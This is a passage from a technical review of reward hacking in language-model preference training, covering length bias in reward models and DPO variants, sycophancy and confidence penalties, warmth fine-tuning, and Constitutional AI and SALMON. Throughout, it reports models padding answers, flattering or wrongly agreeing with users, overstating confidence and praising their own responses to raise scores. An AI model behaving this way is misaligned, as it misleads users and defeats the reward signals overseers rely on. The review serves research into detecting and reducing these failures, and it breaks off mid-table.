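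A reward model can match readers' preferences about length and still be exploitable. ALBM picked the longer answer in about 60% of WebGPT comparisons, almost exactly the human rate, so it probably reproduces the annotators' mistakes along with their good reasons. It also cannot distinguish useful words from useless ones once p is positive. On the bean question, the same bonus that protects the safety warning would reward a paragraph of filler after it, and a policy could learn to add that filler during training.

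Some prompts ask for a particular length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such requests are one reason why human preferences may never be fully independent of length. A score that is independent of length cannot reflect whether an answer respects a 50-word limit. Cai and others address this problem in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, which treats following length instructions and resisting length bias as separate skills. Kim and colleagues object that the pairs in this line of work are only loosely controlled, so a change in length can come with a change in content.

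## Length control in direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so a developer has no reward model or score to adjust, but answers still get longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of short summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and longest when β was smallest.

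### The reward inside the policy

DPO's reward is implicit in the policy: β × log(policy probability / starting probability), leaving out the constant that cancels in comparisons. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum:

implicit reward = β × (log-ratio of token 1 + log-ratio of token 2 + … + log-ratio of the last token)

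A token's log-ratio is the same logarithm computed for that token alone. To show the effect of length, we can count each word of the egg answers as one token and set β to 0.1.

| Average log-ratio per token | Plain, 17 tokens | Padded, 71 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 0.034 | 0.142 |
| −0.02 | −0.034 | −0.142 |

In the top row, training has made the words of both answers about 2% more likely, and the padded answer gets four times the reward only because it has more words. In the bottom row, the words have become about 2% less likely, and the padded answer's penalty is four times as large.

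Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this sum makes DPO favour length whatever the labels are. They say the loss overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. That holds in the top row but not in the bottom one. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can also widen the gap while making both answers less likely.

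The sum is more predictable on answers that the policy writes itself, where it tends to grow with length. At each step, the average log-ratio over the tokens the policy might write next is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers at β = 0.1. Some of that correlation would appear even if training had not favoured length, so the doubling of answer length is better evidence that it did.

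### R-DPO: a length term in the loss

Park and colleagues subtract a charge of α per token from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result is R-DPO (regularised DPO):

loss = −log σ[implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)]

The last term accounts for part of the annotators' choice and leaves less for the policy to fit, even though its sign can seem to favour a longer chosen answer. The discarded bias expert did much the same for Shen and colleagues. With α = 0.0075, the padded egg answer's 54 extra tokens account for its whole lead of 0.405, so a policy that padded half its answers before training would still pad half afterwards. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 would raise the share to 98%, and R-DPO with α = 0.01 would lower it to 21%.

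R-DPO is therefore another form of the fixed length penalty. It deducts the same amount for every extra token, and it fails on the same cases. The safe answer about kidney beans scores 0.7 higher than the unsafe one but is 77 tokens longer. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the safe answer's share of the two answers' combined probability would fall from a half to a third.

Park and colleagues trained with three values of β and two length penalty strengths on each dataset, then had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the dataset's preferred answers. The length penalty brought average length much closer to the starting model's. Win rates rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, and the researchers describe neither change as statistically significant. Their largest gains, nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR, come from comparing length-penalised models at low β with unpenalised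 models of similar answer length at β = 0.5. This suggests that a length penalty controls length with less loss of quality than a strong KL penalty, but not that it improves a model at a given β.

On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and its win rate never exceeded the level it had reached by then. With the length penalty, the win rate kept improving for two epochs, and the final model beat the ordinary one with answers almost half as long.

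#### The disputed drop on TL;DR

Lamparth and colleagues dispute one of the results. At β = 0.05, the win rate on TL;DR fell from about 0.56 without a penalty to about 0.45 with the weaker penalty and 0.44 with the stronger one. They estimate that this drop is significant.

A rough calculation supports them if this comparison is considered alone. With 256 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so a drop of 11 points is 2.5 standard errors from zero. But there were twelve penalised settings, and in twelve independent comparisons at least one gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The results for the two penalties aren't independent confirmations either, because both are compared with the same unpenalised baseline. Each setting was also trained only once, and GPT-4's bias toward longer text may account for part of the drop.

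Lamparth and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a later test by Yuan and others on Llama 2 70B. R-DPO shortened the answers, but the length-controlled win rate and the MT-Bench score both stayed flat or fell. The MT-Bench judge does not adjust for length.

They also note that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of the 12 penalised settings. The penalty shortened the answers, but the implicit reward still depended on length. Because the implicit reward is a sum that grows with length on such answers anyway, the figure cannot be used to measure how much of an exploit remained.

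### SimPO: the average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the starting model from the loss and divide by length:

loss = −log σ[β × (average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected) − γ]

The averages run over each answer's tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Without the division by length, the loss would compare total log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer answer usually has a lower total. When annotators prefer the longer answer, training has to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to give it the higher total. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the models wrote long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral model with only basic instruction training, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the released chat version.

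SimPO scores answers by their average log-probability per token, on the assumption that this is a fair way to compare answers of different lengths. Padding can break that assumption because it is often easy to predict. If the words of the plain egg answer have an average log-probability of −1, adding 54 words of padding that average −0.5 raises the answer's average to −0.62. In tests on new answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. Meng and colleagues caution that this correlation does not determine how much a model writes. Despite its higher correlation, DPO produced answers about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter.

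They tuned each method separately and compared length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, basic training | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, basic training | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO performed best in all four settings, while R-DPO hardly differed from DPO in three of them. Setting γ to zero lowered SimPO's score by 4.7 points on the first Mistral model and 1.2 on the second, so its lead does not come from length control alone. The gains did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, the Mistral chat model's accuracy was 40.5% before training, 40.3% after DPO and 35.3% after SimPO.

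With other data, SimPO can make answers far too short. When Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. One reply was just "Sure!", where the preferred answer in the dataset had offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 78.9% of the time, so the problem did not show in the win rate. On TL;DR, some summaries were ungrammatical and the win rate was 33.3%. SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting model, which may explain why its results depend so much on tuning.

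Dividing by length also does not correct unreliable labels. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that both DPO and SimPO can fail when the data barely covers a poor answer. In their example with three possible answers, the best one is well covered, but a single comparison that happens to favour a rarely sampled bad answer draws the policy towards it. The probability of this is at least about 10%, whatever the values of β and γ, and the policy then loses more than 0.15 in reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

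### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues keep DPO's log-ratios but count the same number of tokens from each answer. If the chosen answer has 71 tokens and the rejected one 17, their method, SamPO, draws 17 of the 71 at random:

loss = −log σ[β × (sum of T log-ratios from chosen − sum of T log-ratios from rejected)], where T is the shorter answer's length

Averaged over many draws, this equals T times the difference between the two average log-ratios. SamPO therefore treats a small random sample of tokens as representative of the whole answer. In this example, if the long answer's only error were one wrong number, the draw would include that token 24% of the time.

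To test whether DPO's loss was at fault, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated ratings. The chosen answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. Tülu 2 13B averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after DPO on the first set and 40.6 after DPO on the second. The second set also lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 before training to 6.0. SamPO averaged 49.7 with the second set, so the pairs were evidently usable. This is good evidence that DPO's loss handles short chosen answers badly, even if the simple account of over- and underestimated rewards is incomplete.

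They then trained two models on the full dataset with each loss. The win rates are length-controlled.

| Loss | Tülu 2 13B | Tokens | Llama 3 8B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8% | 336 | 31.3% | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

SamPO did best on both models, but Tülu's answers still grew by 77 tokens. A version that averaged the log-ratios instead of sampling them reached 14.5% on Tülu with 283 tokens. Lu and colleagues think averaging smooths away useful differences between tokens. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens against 54, but they won more often (65.7% against 61.0%).

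In a human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, annotators accepted 78.2% of its answers after SamPO training and 72.0% after DPO training. They marked answers only as acceptable or incorrect, which would miss most differences in padding or tone.

### Later tests and variants

Averaging has stayed in use more than the explicit length term. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained eight open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM 3, with length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's summed log-ratio by its length but keeps the starting model as the reference. For a 100-token answer, the β of 5 used for most of them has the same effect as 0.05 on the undivided sum, which is within DPO's usual range of 0.1 or less. The paper calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", which is true of this version but not of the original loss.

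SimPO remains a standard baseline. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) found that several other variants did not consistently improve on it. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (73.1% against 66.9%) but a lower raw win rate (66.1% against 70.4%). The pattern was the same on Llama 3 8B, with smaller differences. SimPO's answers were about 8% shorter on both models, but it is impossible to tell from the two win rates whether they left out padding or useful detail.

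Another option is to correct the labels and leave the loss unchanged. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model to rely less on length, then uses its scores to choose the pairs for ordinary DPO. This addresses a gap in SimPO and SamPO, which still train on every comparison in which annotators rewarded padding.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied pairs in which length is only one of several differences in style. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents it had recently learned, and paired each reference answer with the model's own. The reference answer was always marked as preferred, although in about two thirds of pairs the two answers agreed on the facts and differed only in style. SamPO corrects only for length, so DPO can still learn the differences in format and phrasing.

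Yamamoto and Kawahara's method uses an AI judge to find the pairs that differ only in style, then swaps the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. It weights the swapped pairs so that their effect on style cancels that of the factual pairs. With two factual pairs and three stylistic ones, each swapped pair gets a weight of 2/3, and 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This improved accuracy where ordinary DPO did not. The effects cancel exactly only on average, at the start of training, and if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Swapping most of the pairs also made the model less likely to produce the token that ends an answer, and it repeated itself endlessly until Yamamoto and Kawahara left that token out of the loss.

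## Penalties on flattery, false confidence and warmth

Every correction for length starts from a count of words, tokens or characters, but tone can't be counted this way. To penalise flattery or agreement, a developer needs a detector, usually a model trained on labelled examples. The detector has to take into account whether the user is right, as well as how the reply is worded. If one user writes "I think soaked kidney beans can go straight into the slow cooker" and another writes "I think soaked kidney beans need boiling first", the reply "Yes, that's right" is dangerous for the first user and correct for the second, but a detector that recognises only agreement penalises both replies equally. Any detector also makes mistakes, and once its output is part of the reward, training favours the flattering answers it misses.

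### What preference data reward

Sharma and colleagues argued early on that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. They tested five 2023 assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

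They then tested how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored an answer that convincingly agreed with the user above a bare correction in 95% of cases. When the correction also explained the error, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The 95% figure probably overstates the effect of agreement itself, because the bare corrections gave no details and each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 samples.

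Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so preference training cannot be its only source.

Sharma and colleagues made a simple change to the reward model by placing a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N selection with this prefix consistently gave less sycophantic answers than selection without it. Much room for improvement remained. When the ordinary reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model, about 75% of its choices on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal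 judge that always preferred the truth.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues work out how large a penalty on agreement has to be. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the starting model's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. For each group, average exp(reward/β), and call the results m_agree and m_correct. Training makes agreement more common exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. The smallest penalty that prevents the increase is

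penalty = β × log(m_agree / m_correct)

or zero if the logarithm is negative. The trainer subtracts it from the reward of every agreeing answer to that prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce.

In an invented example, a user wrongly believes that soaked beans can go straight into the slow cooker, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. The reward model gives every correction 1.0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0.8, while the tenth is persuasive and scores 1.6. Agreeing answers therefore average 0.88, less than corrections score.

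| β | Agreement after ordinary training | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.37 |

As β falls, the few persuasive answers dominate m_agree, and a penalty based on average scores would not account for this. The right penalty keeps agreement at 20% but does not lower it, because the method only prevents an increase. It also doesn't change which agreeing answers training favours. In this example, one agreeing answer in ten was persuasive before training. At β = 0.1, nearly all of them are persuasive afterwards even with the penalty, so the policy would mislead the user as often as before, but more convincingly.

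The same analysis shows that, under the Bradley–Terry model, whether a reward model favours agreement depends on the average log-odds with which annotators choose agreeing answers over corrections, not on how often they choose them. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of nine corrections, but only 1% with a tenth, excellent correction. It wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the heavy loss to the tenth correction outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement. The reward model therefore favours correction on average.

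Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, nor have they trained a model with the penalty. Applying the penalty requires detecting both false beliefs in prompts and agreement in answers. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they derive a single penalty shared across prompts. They warn that any real detector will make errors, partly because soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit those errors.

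### A probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a detector from the reward model's own hidden states. Their probe is a one-layer classifier that reads those states and outputs a score S, which is positive for answers it classes as sycophantic:

corrected reward = reward − λ × S

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did across 32 answers to the same request. The original reward therefore had more influence than the penalty.

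The probe's training examples determined what it detected. One set contained opinion questions, where the sycophantic answer always agreed with the user. A probe trained on this set alone gave a positive score to any agreement, so it would have penalised agreeing that the Earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. They also included open questions and comments on poems, for a total of about 400 examples. The probe they chose classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

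In the main test, a chat model commented on 300 poems under three conditions: the user gave no opinion, claimed to like the poem, or claimed to dislike it. The positivity gap is how much more often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. When UltraRM, a public reward model, was used to pick the best of N comments, the gap widened as N grew to 32. With the probe penalty, the gap narrowed instead. With another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further.

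This is good evidence that the penalty can counter a reward model's preference for flattery, but best-of-N selection is an easy test because the policy never changes and so cannot learn to write flattery that the probe misses. The positivity gap also ignores the quality of the comments, so a model that wrote the same bland remarks about every poem would have no gap. In the poem examples used for training, the non-sycophantic comment was always neutral, so the probe may penalise praise that a good poem deserves. Fein and colleagues had difficulty separating sycophantic from justified agreement with a linear classifier, which is another reason to doubt that such a probe works well beyond its training examples.

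### A reward from the model's own answers

Another approach scores the policy's answers against each other instead of using a detector. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys whose organisers don't know the right answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted.

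Here the respondents are 64 samples from the policy, all replying to the same true/false question while a user presses an opinion. Each sample receives

reward = log(actual share of its answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ its own prediction)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

Suppose the user is wrong and 24 of the 64 samples, or 37.5%, repeat the user's opinion. If every sample had predicted that 50% would repeat it, repeating the opinion would earn log(0.375/0.5) = −0.29 from the first term, and the honest answer would earn +0.22. But if every sample had predicted 30%, repeating the opinion would earn +0.22 and the honest answer −0.11. The KL term counters this by penalising inaccurate predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group whose members make the best predictions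 they can, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one. They don't prove that training reaches that state. An honest answer here is one that matches the model's belief, which can still be false.

On SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the method reduced the share of 100 test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without pressure fell by two points. The method did not transfer well to other models on this test. With an ordinary prompt, the rate of changed answers rose by 0.7 to 3 points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It fell by 9 points for Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to pick a version from before training went wrong.

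Phi-3's failure shows how easily a policy can satisfy a measure of sycophancy. It had begun to give the same answer with and without the user's opinion. SmolLM3 did the same when Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the KL term from the reward. Its rate of changed answers fell by 24 points under the prompt used in training, but its validation accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

The method also uses a lot of computation. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, with users' opinions added at random, cut the rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. The Truth Serum reward is therefore most attractive where nobody has the correct answers. All of these tests used questions with two possible answers, so they are weak evidence about praise or tone in longer replies.

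### Rewarding stated confidence

Confidence is easier to measure because a model can state it as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had reward models compare two copies of the same RewardBench answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. Similarly, after PPO or DPO, chat models put most of their confidence scores near the top of the scale, while their earlier versions had spread them more widely.

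Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that annotators chose and low confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C keeps the reward model as it is, scores the answer with the confidence label removed, and then adjusts the result:

corrected reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1 here. An answer that scores above the running average gains from high confidence, and one that scores below it gains from low confidence.

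Both methods treat the reward model's or the annotators' judgment as a sign of correctness, so existing biases carry over into the new reward. For example, the padded egg answer scored 1.4 and the plain one 1.0. If the running average is 1.2 and the stated confidence is 90% for both, PPO-C raises the padded answer to 1.56 and lowers the plain one to 0.84, although their cooking advice is equally correct. The correction for false confidence would then increase the padded answer's lead by 80%, from 0.40 to 0.72.

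Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six sets of questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On GSM8K, PPO-M reduced Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with PPO on an uncorrected reward model. General quality, as measured by Arena-Hard, changed little. Llama scored 14.6 with ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C, while Mistral scored 10.5, 9.9 and 11.4.

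A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 89% of the time and always states 89% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help the user judge any particular answer. Mistral came close to this on SciQ, a set of science questions, when it answered without written reasoning. PPO-M cut its calibration error from 0.097 to 0.011, but the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 55% to 51%, where 50% is no better than guessing. On GSM8K with written reasoning, that probability rose from 52% to 60%, so the confidence scores became more informative there.

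### Training for warmth

A penalty on warmth makes sense only if warmth affects more than style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style and fine-tuned each model to imitate the rewrites. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact and add little text, but also to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

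The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The table shows the increase in error rate in percentage points, as estimated by several regressions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
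| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests (4.9 to 8.6 points).

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

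The result applies to warmth as these instructions defined it, a combination of kindness and validation. It doesn't show that a sentence of condolence makes the advice after it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, but leave open whether that would preserve both qualities.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effects of including warmth in the reward. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using either the rubric for a value or one for its opposite.

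After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed in 39.9% of test cases when trained with the rubrics for these values, 36.9% with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Each of the 20 values led to more wrong agreement than its opposite, but the difference was small, and rewarding the opposite of warmth lowered the rate by only one percentage point compared with the neutral judge. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values increased wrong agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

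### Tone in deployed assistants

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a prominent case of a tone exploit reaching the public. Shapira and colleagues consider it consistent with their analysis because OpenAI attributed the change to excessive weight on short-term preference signals, which included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. However, the rollback reversed the whole update, so it cannot show how much that reward contributed.

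Users in trial comparisons preferred the update, so user preference is a poor guide to whether a correction for tone has gone too far. People, especially those who are grieving, can reasonably complain that an assistant has become cold, but that doesn't show that its answers have become less accurate. Overcorrection would show up as errors, such as disputing a true statement, hedging on a settled fact or withholding praise that good work deserves. By that standard, the cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained show little sign of overcorrection.

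Deployed models differ widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Many assistants store a profile of the user and add it to later conversations. Placing a matching one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with the message alone. Tests on isolated prompts can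 therefore understate sycophancy in assistants that store user profiles.

These rates do not measure overcorrection, because they count only wrongful agreement and none of the claims in the test messages are plainly true. The claims are all false, contested or impossible to verify, so a model that disputed everything its users told it would get a perfect score of 0%.

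## Written principles as the source of the reward

A model can be told in one sentence to agree with users when they are right and correct them when they are wrong, but the detectors and probes for tone struggled with this distinction. Constitutional training collects such sentences in a written constitution and uses them as the source of the reward. A principle can cover cases that no word count or linear probe can separate, but how well it does so depends on how well the AI judge applies it.

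### From a principle to a reward

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed the method to train assistants of up to 52 billion parameters to handle harmful requests without human labels for harm. It has four steps:

1. **Critique and revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt. It then criticises its own answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it first names an app, then notes the invasion of privacy, then advises against it. The researchers collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a fresh language model on them, together with ordinary helpful answers.
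2. **Comparison under a principle.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge reads both along with one of 16 principles, and the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label.
3. **Reward model.** A reward model trains on these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model trains against the reward model, as in ordinary preference training.

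The critiques in the first step were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Further revisions continued to raise harmlessness scores and lower helpfulness scores.

These principles applied only to harmlessness. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and none of the 16 principles mentions length, so any preference for long answers in the human labels affected the reward as before.

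When a constitution is used this way, only the judge receives the principles during reinforcement learning, and their effect ends up in the policy's weights. Deleting the constitution after training therefore doesn't change the model. The finished model receives a system prompt, by contrast, as text before each conversation, so deleting the prompt removes its effect at once.

A written principle also differs from a numerical penalty because it doesn't subtract a fixed amount for something a program can count. Under "choose the answer that helps the user most without unnecessary words", a competent judge would pick the plain egg answer and the safe bean answer, whereas the penalty of 0.01 per word failed to select both. But a judge that lacks information about the toxin in kidney beans might pick the unsafe answer because it is shorter.

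### Harsh answers and stock reassurance

Constitutional training soon produced its own tone exploit. Bai and colleagues report that over-trained models became too harsh with people who had sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They call this a case of Goodhart's law. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The answer rejects the idea, then tells the user that they are worthy exactly as they are and offers to listen.

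The wording of the principles may explain both habits. Five of the 16 favor a polite, friendly, cordial or pleasant answer, and one of the revision instructions is to write what a caring friend or therapist would say. Other principles favor the more ethical answer, which a judge could easily take to mean the one that condemns the user more strongly. Bai and colleagues did not test which principles caused which habit.

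They responded mainly by rewriting some principles. Three of the 16 tell the judge to avoid a scolding tone. One covers answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", another covers answers that sound accusatory, and the third covers answers that sound condescending or condemnatory. None mentions reassurance. The researchers say the rewording seemed to improve behaviour, but they give no counts of harsh or formulaic answers before and after.

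They also drew a different principle at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust. In addition, they limited how confident the labels could be. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it almost always gave one answer a probability near 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting these labels to between 40% and 60% worked best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of log(99/1), or about 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.405. The limit weakens the judge's mistaken preferences, but it shrinks the gap between good and bad answers just as much.

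Some of the reassurance seems to have survived. In the published samples, "I'm here to support you" appears in a reply about a violent husband, but also in a reply to someone who asks "Can you trust Asians?", where it is out of place. The crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings would probably not have exposed this problem, because an unnecessary kind sentence isn't harmful.

### SALMON: adding rules during training

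Rewording a principle in this method requires relabelling the comparisons and training a new reward model. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training a reward model that takes the principles as input along with the prompt and the answer. A developer who notices an exploit can add a rule against it and change the scores without retraining the reward model.

To build the training data, the starting chat model wrote two answers to each prompt and judged them under ten principles, including Concise, Ethical and Specific. Its score for a principle was the difference between its log-probabilities for choosing A and B, averaged over both orders of presentation. Each training example then showed the reward model a random subset of the principles, with some reversed, and the principle with the largest difference decided the winner. The paper gives this example:

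| Principle shown | Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A leads by 1 |
| Ethical, reversed | 3 | 5 | A leads by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A leads by 1 |

Answer A wins because the reversed principle favors the less ethical answer. Sun and colleagues say that the reward model learned to follow prohibitions from the reversed principles. Their reversal of Concise, however, favors an answer that avoids addressing the task. That is the opposite of directness rather than brevity, so the reward model probably learned little about padding from it.

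The reinforcement learning stage used a different list of 14 principles and drew three at random for each prompt:

- Honest and Accurate, Candor, Consistent Reasoning, Numerical Sensitive
- Ethical, Privacy Protection
- Educational and Engaging, Comprehensive, Analytical Structure, Vivid
- Creative, Multilingual, Natural Language, Stand-Alone

The Concise principle is missing, and the principles in the third row all encourage longer or livelier responses. Analytical Structure, for instance, calls for a summary followed by numerous key points, each analyzed thoroughly.

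In preliminary runs, the policy learned three ways to raise its score. It gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answer, and taught more than the user had asked for, for example by adding similar problems after solving a maths problem. The last habit seems to come from applying the "Educational and Engaging" principle too strongly. Sun and colleagues added a rule against each habit to the reward model's principles. The rule against self-praise was "The AI should avoid commenting its own response".

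#### Evidence that the rules worked

The best evidence comes from a test of self-praise, in which Sun and colleagues took human comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and added a few sentences of praise, beginning "This response perfectly engages with the instruction." The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice.

| Model giving the judgment | Original comparisons | With self-praise added |
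|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 71.8% | 56.3% |
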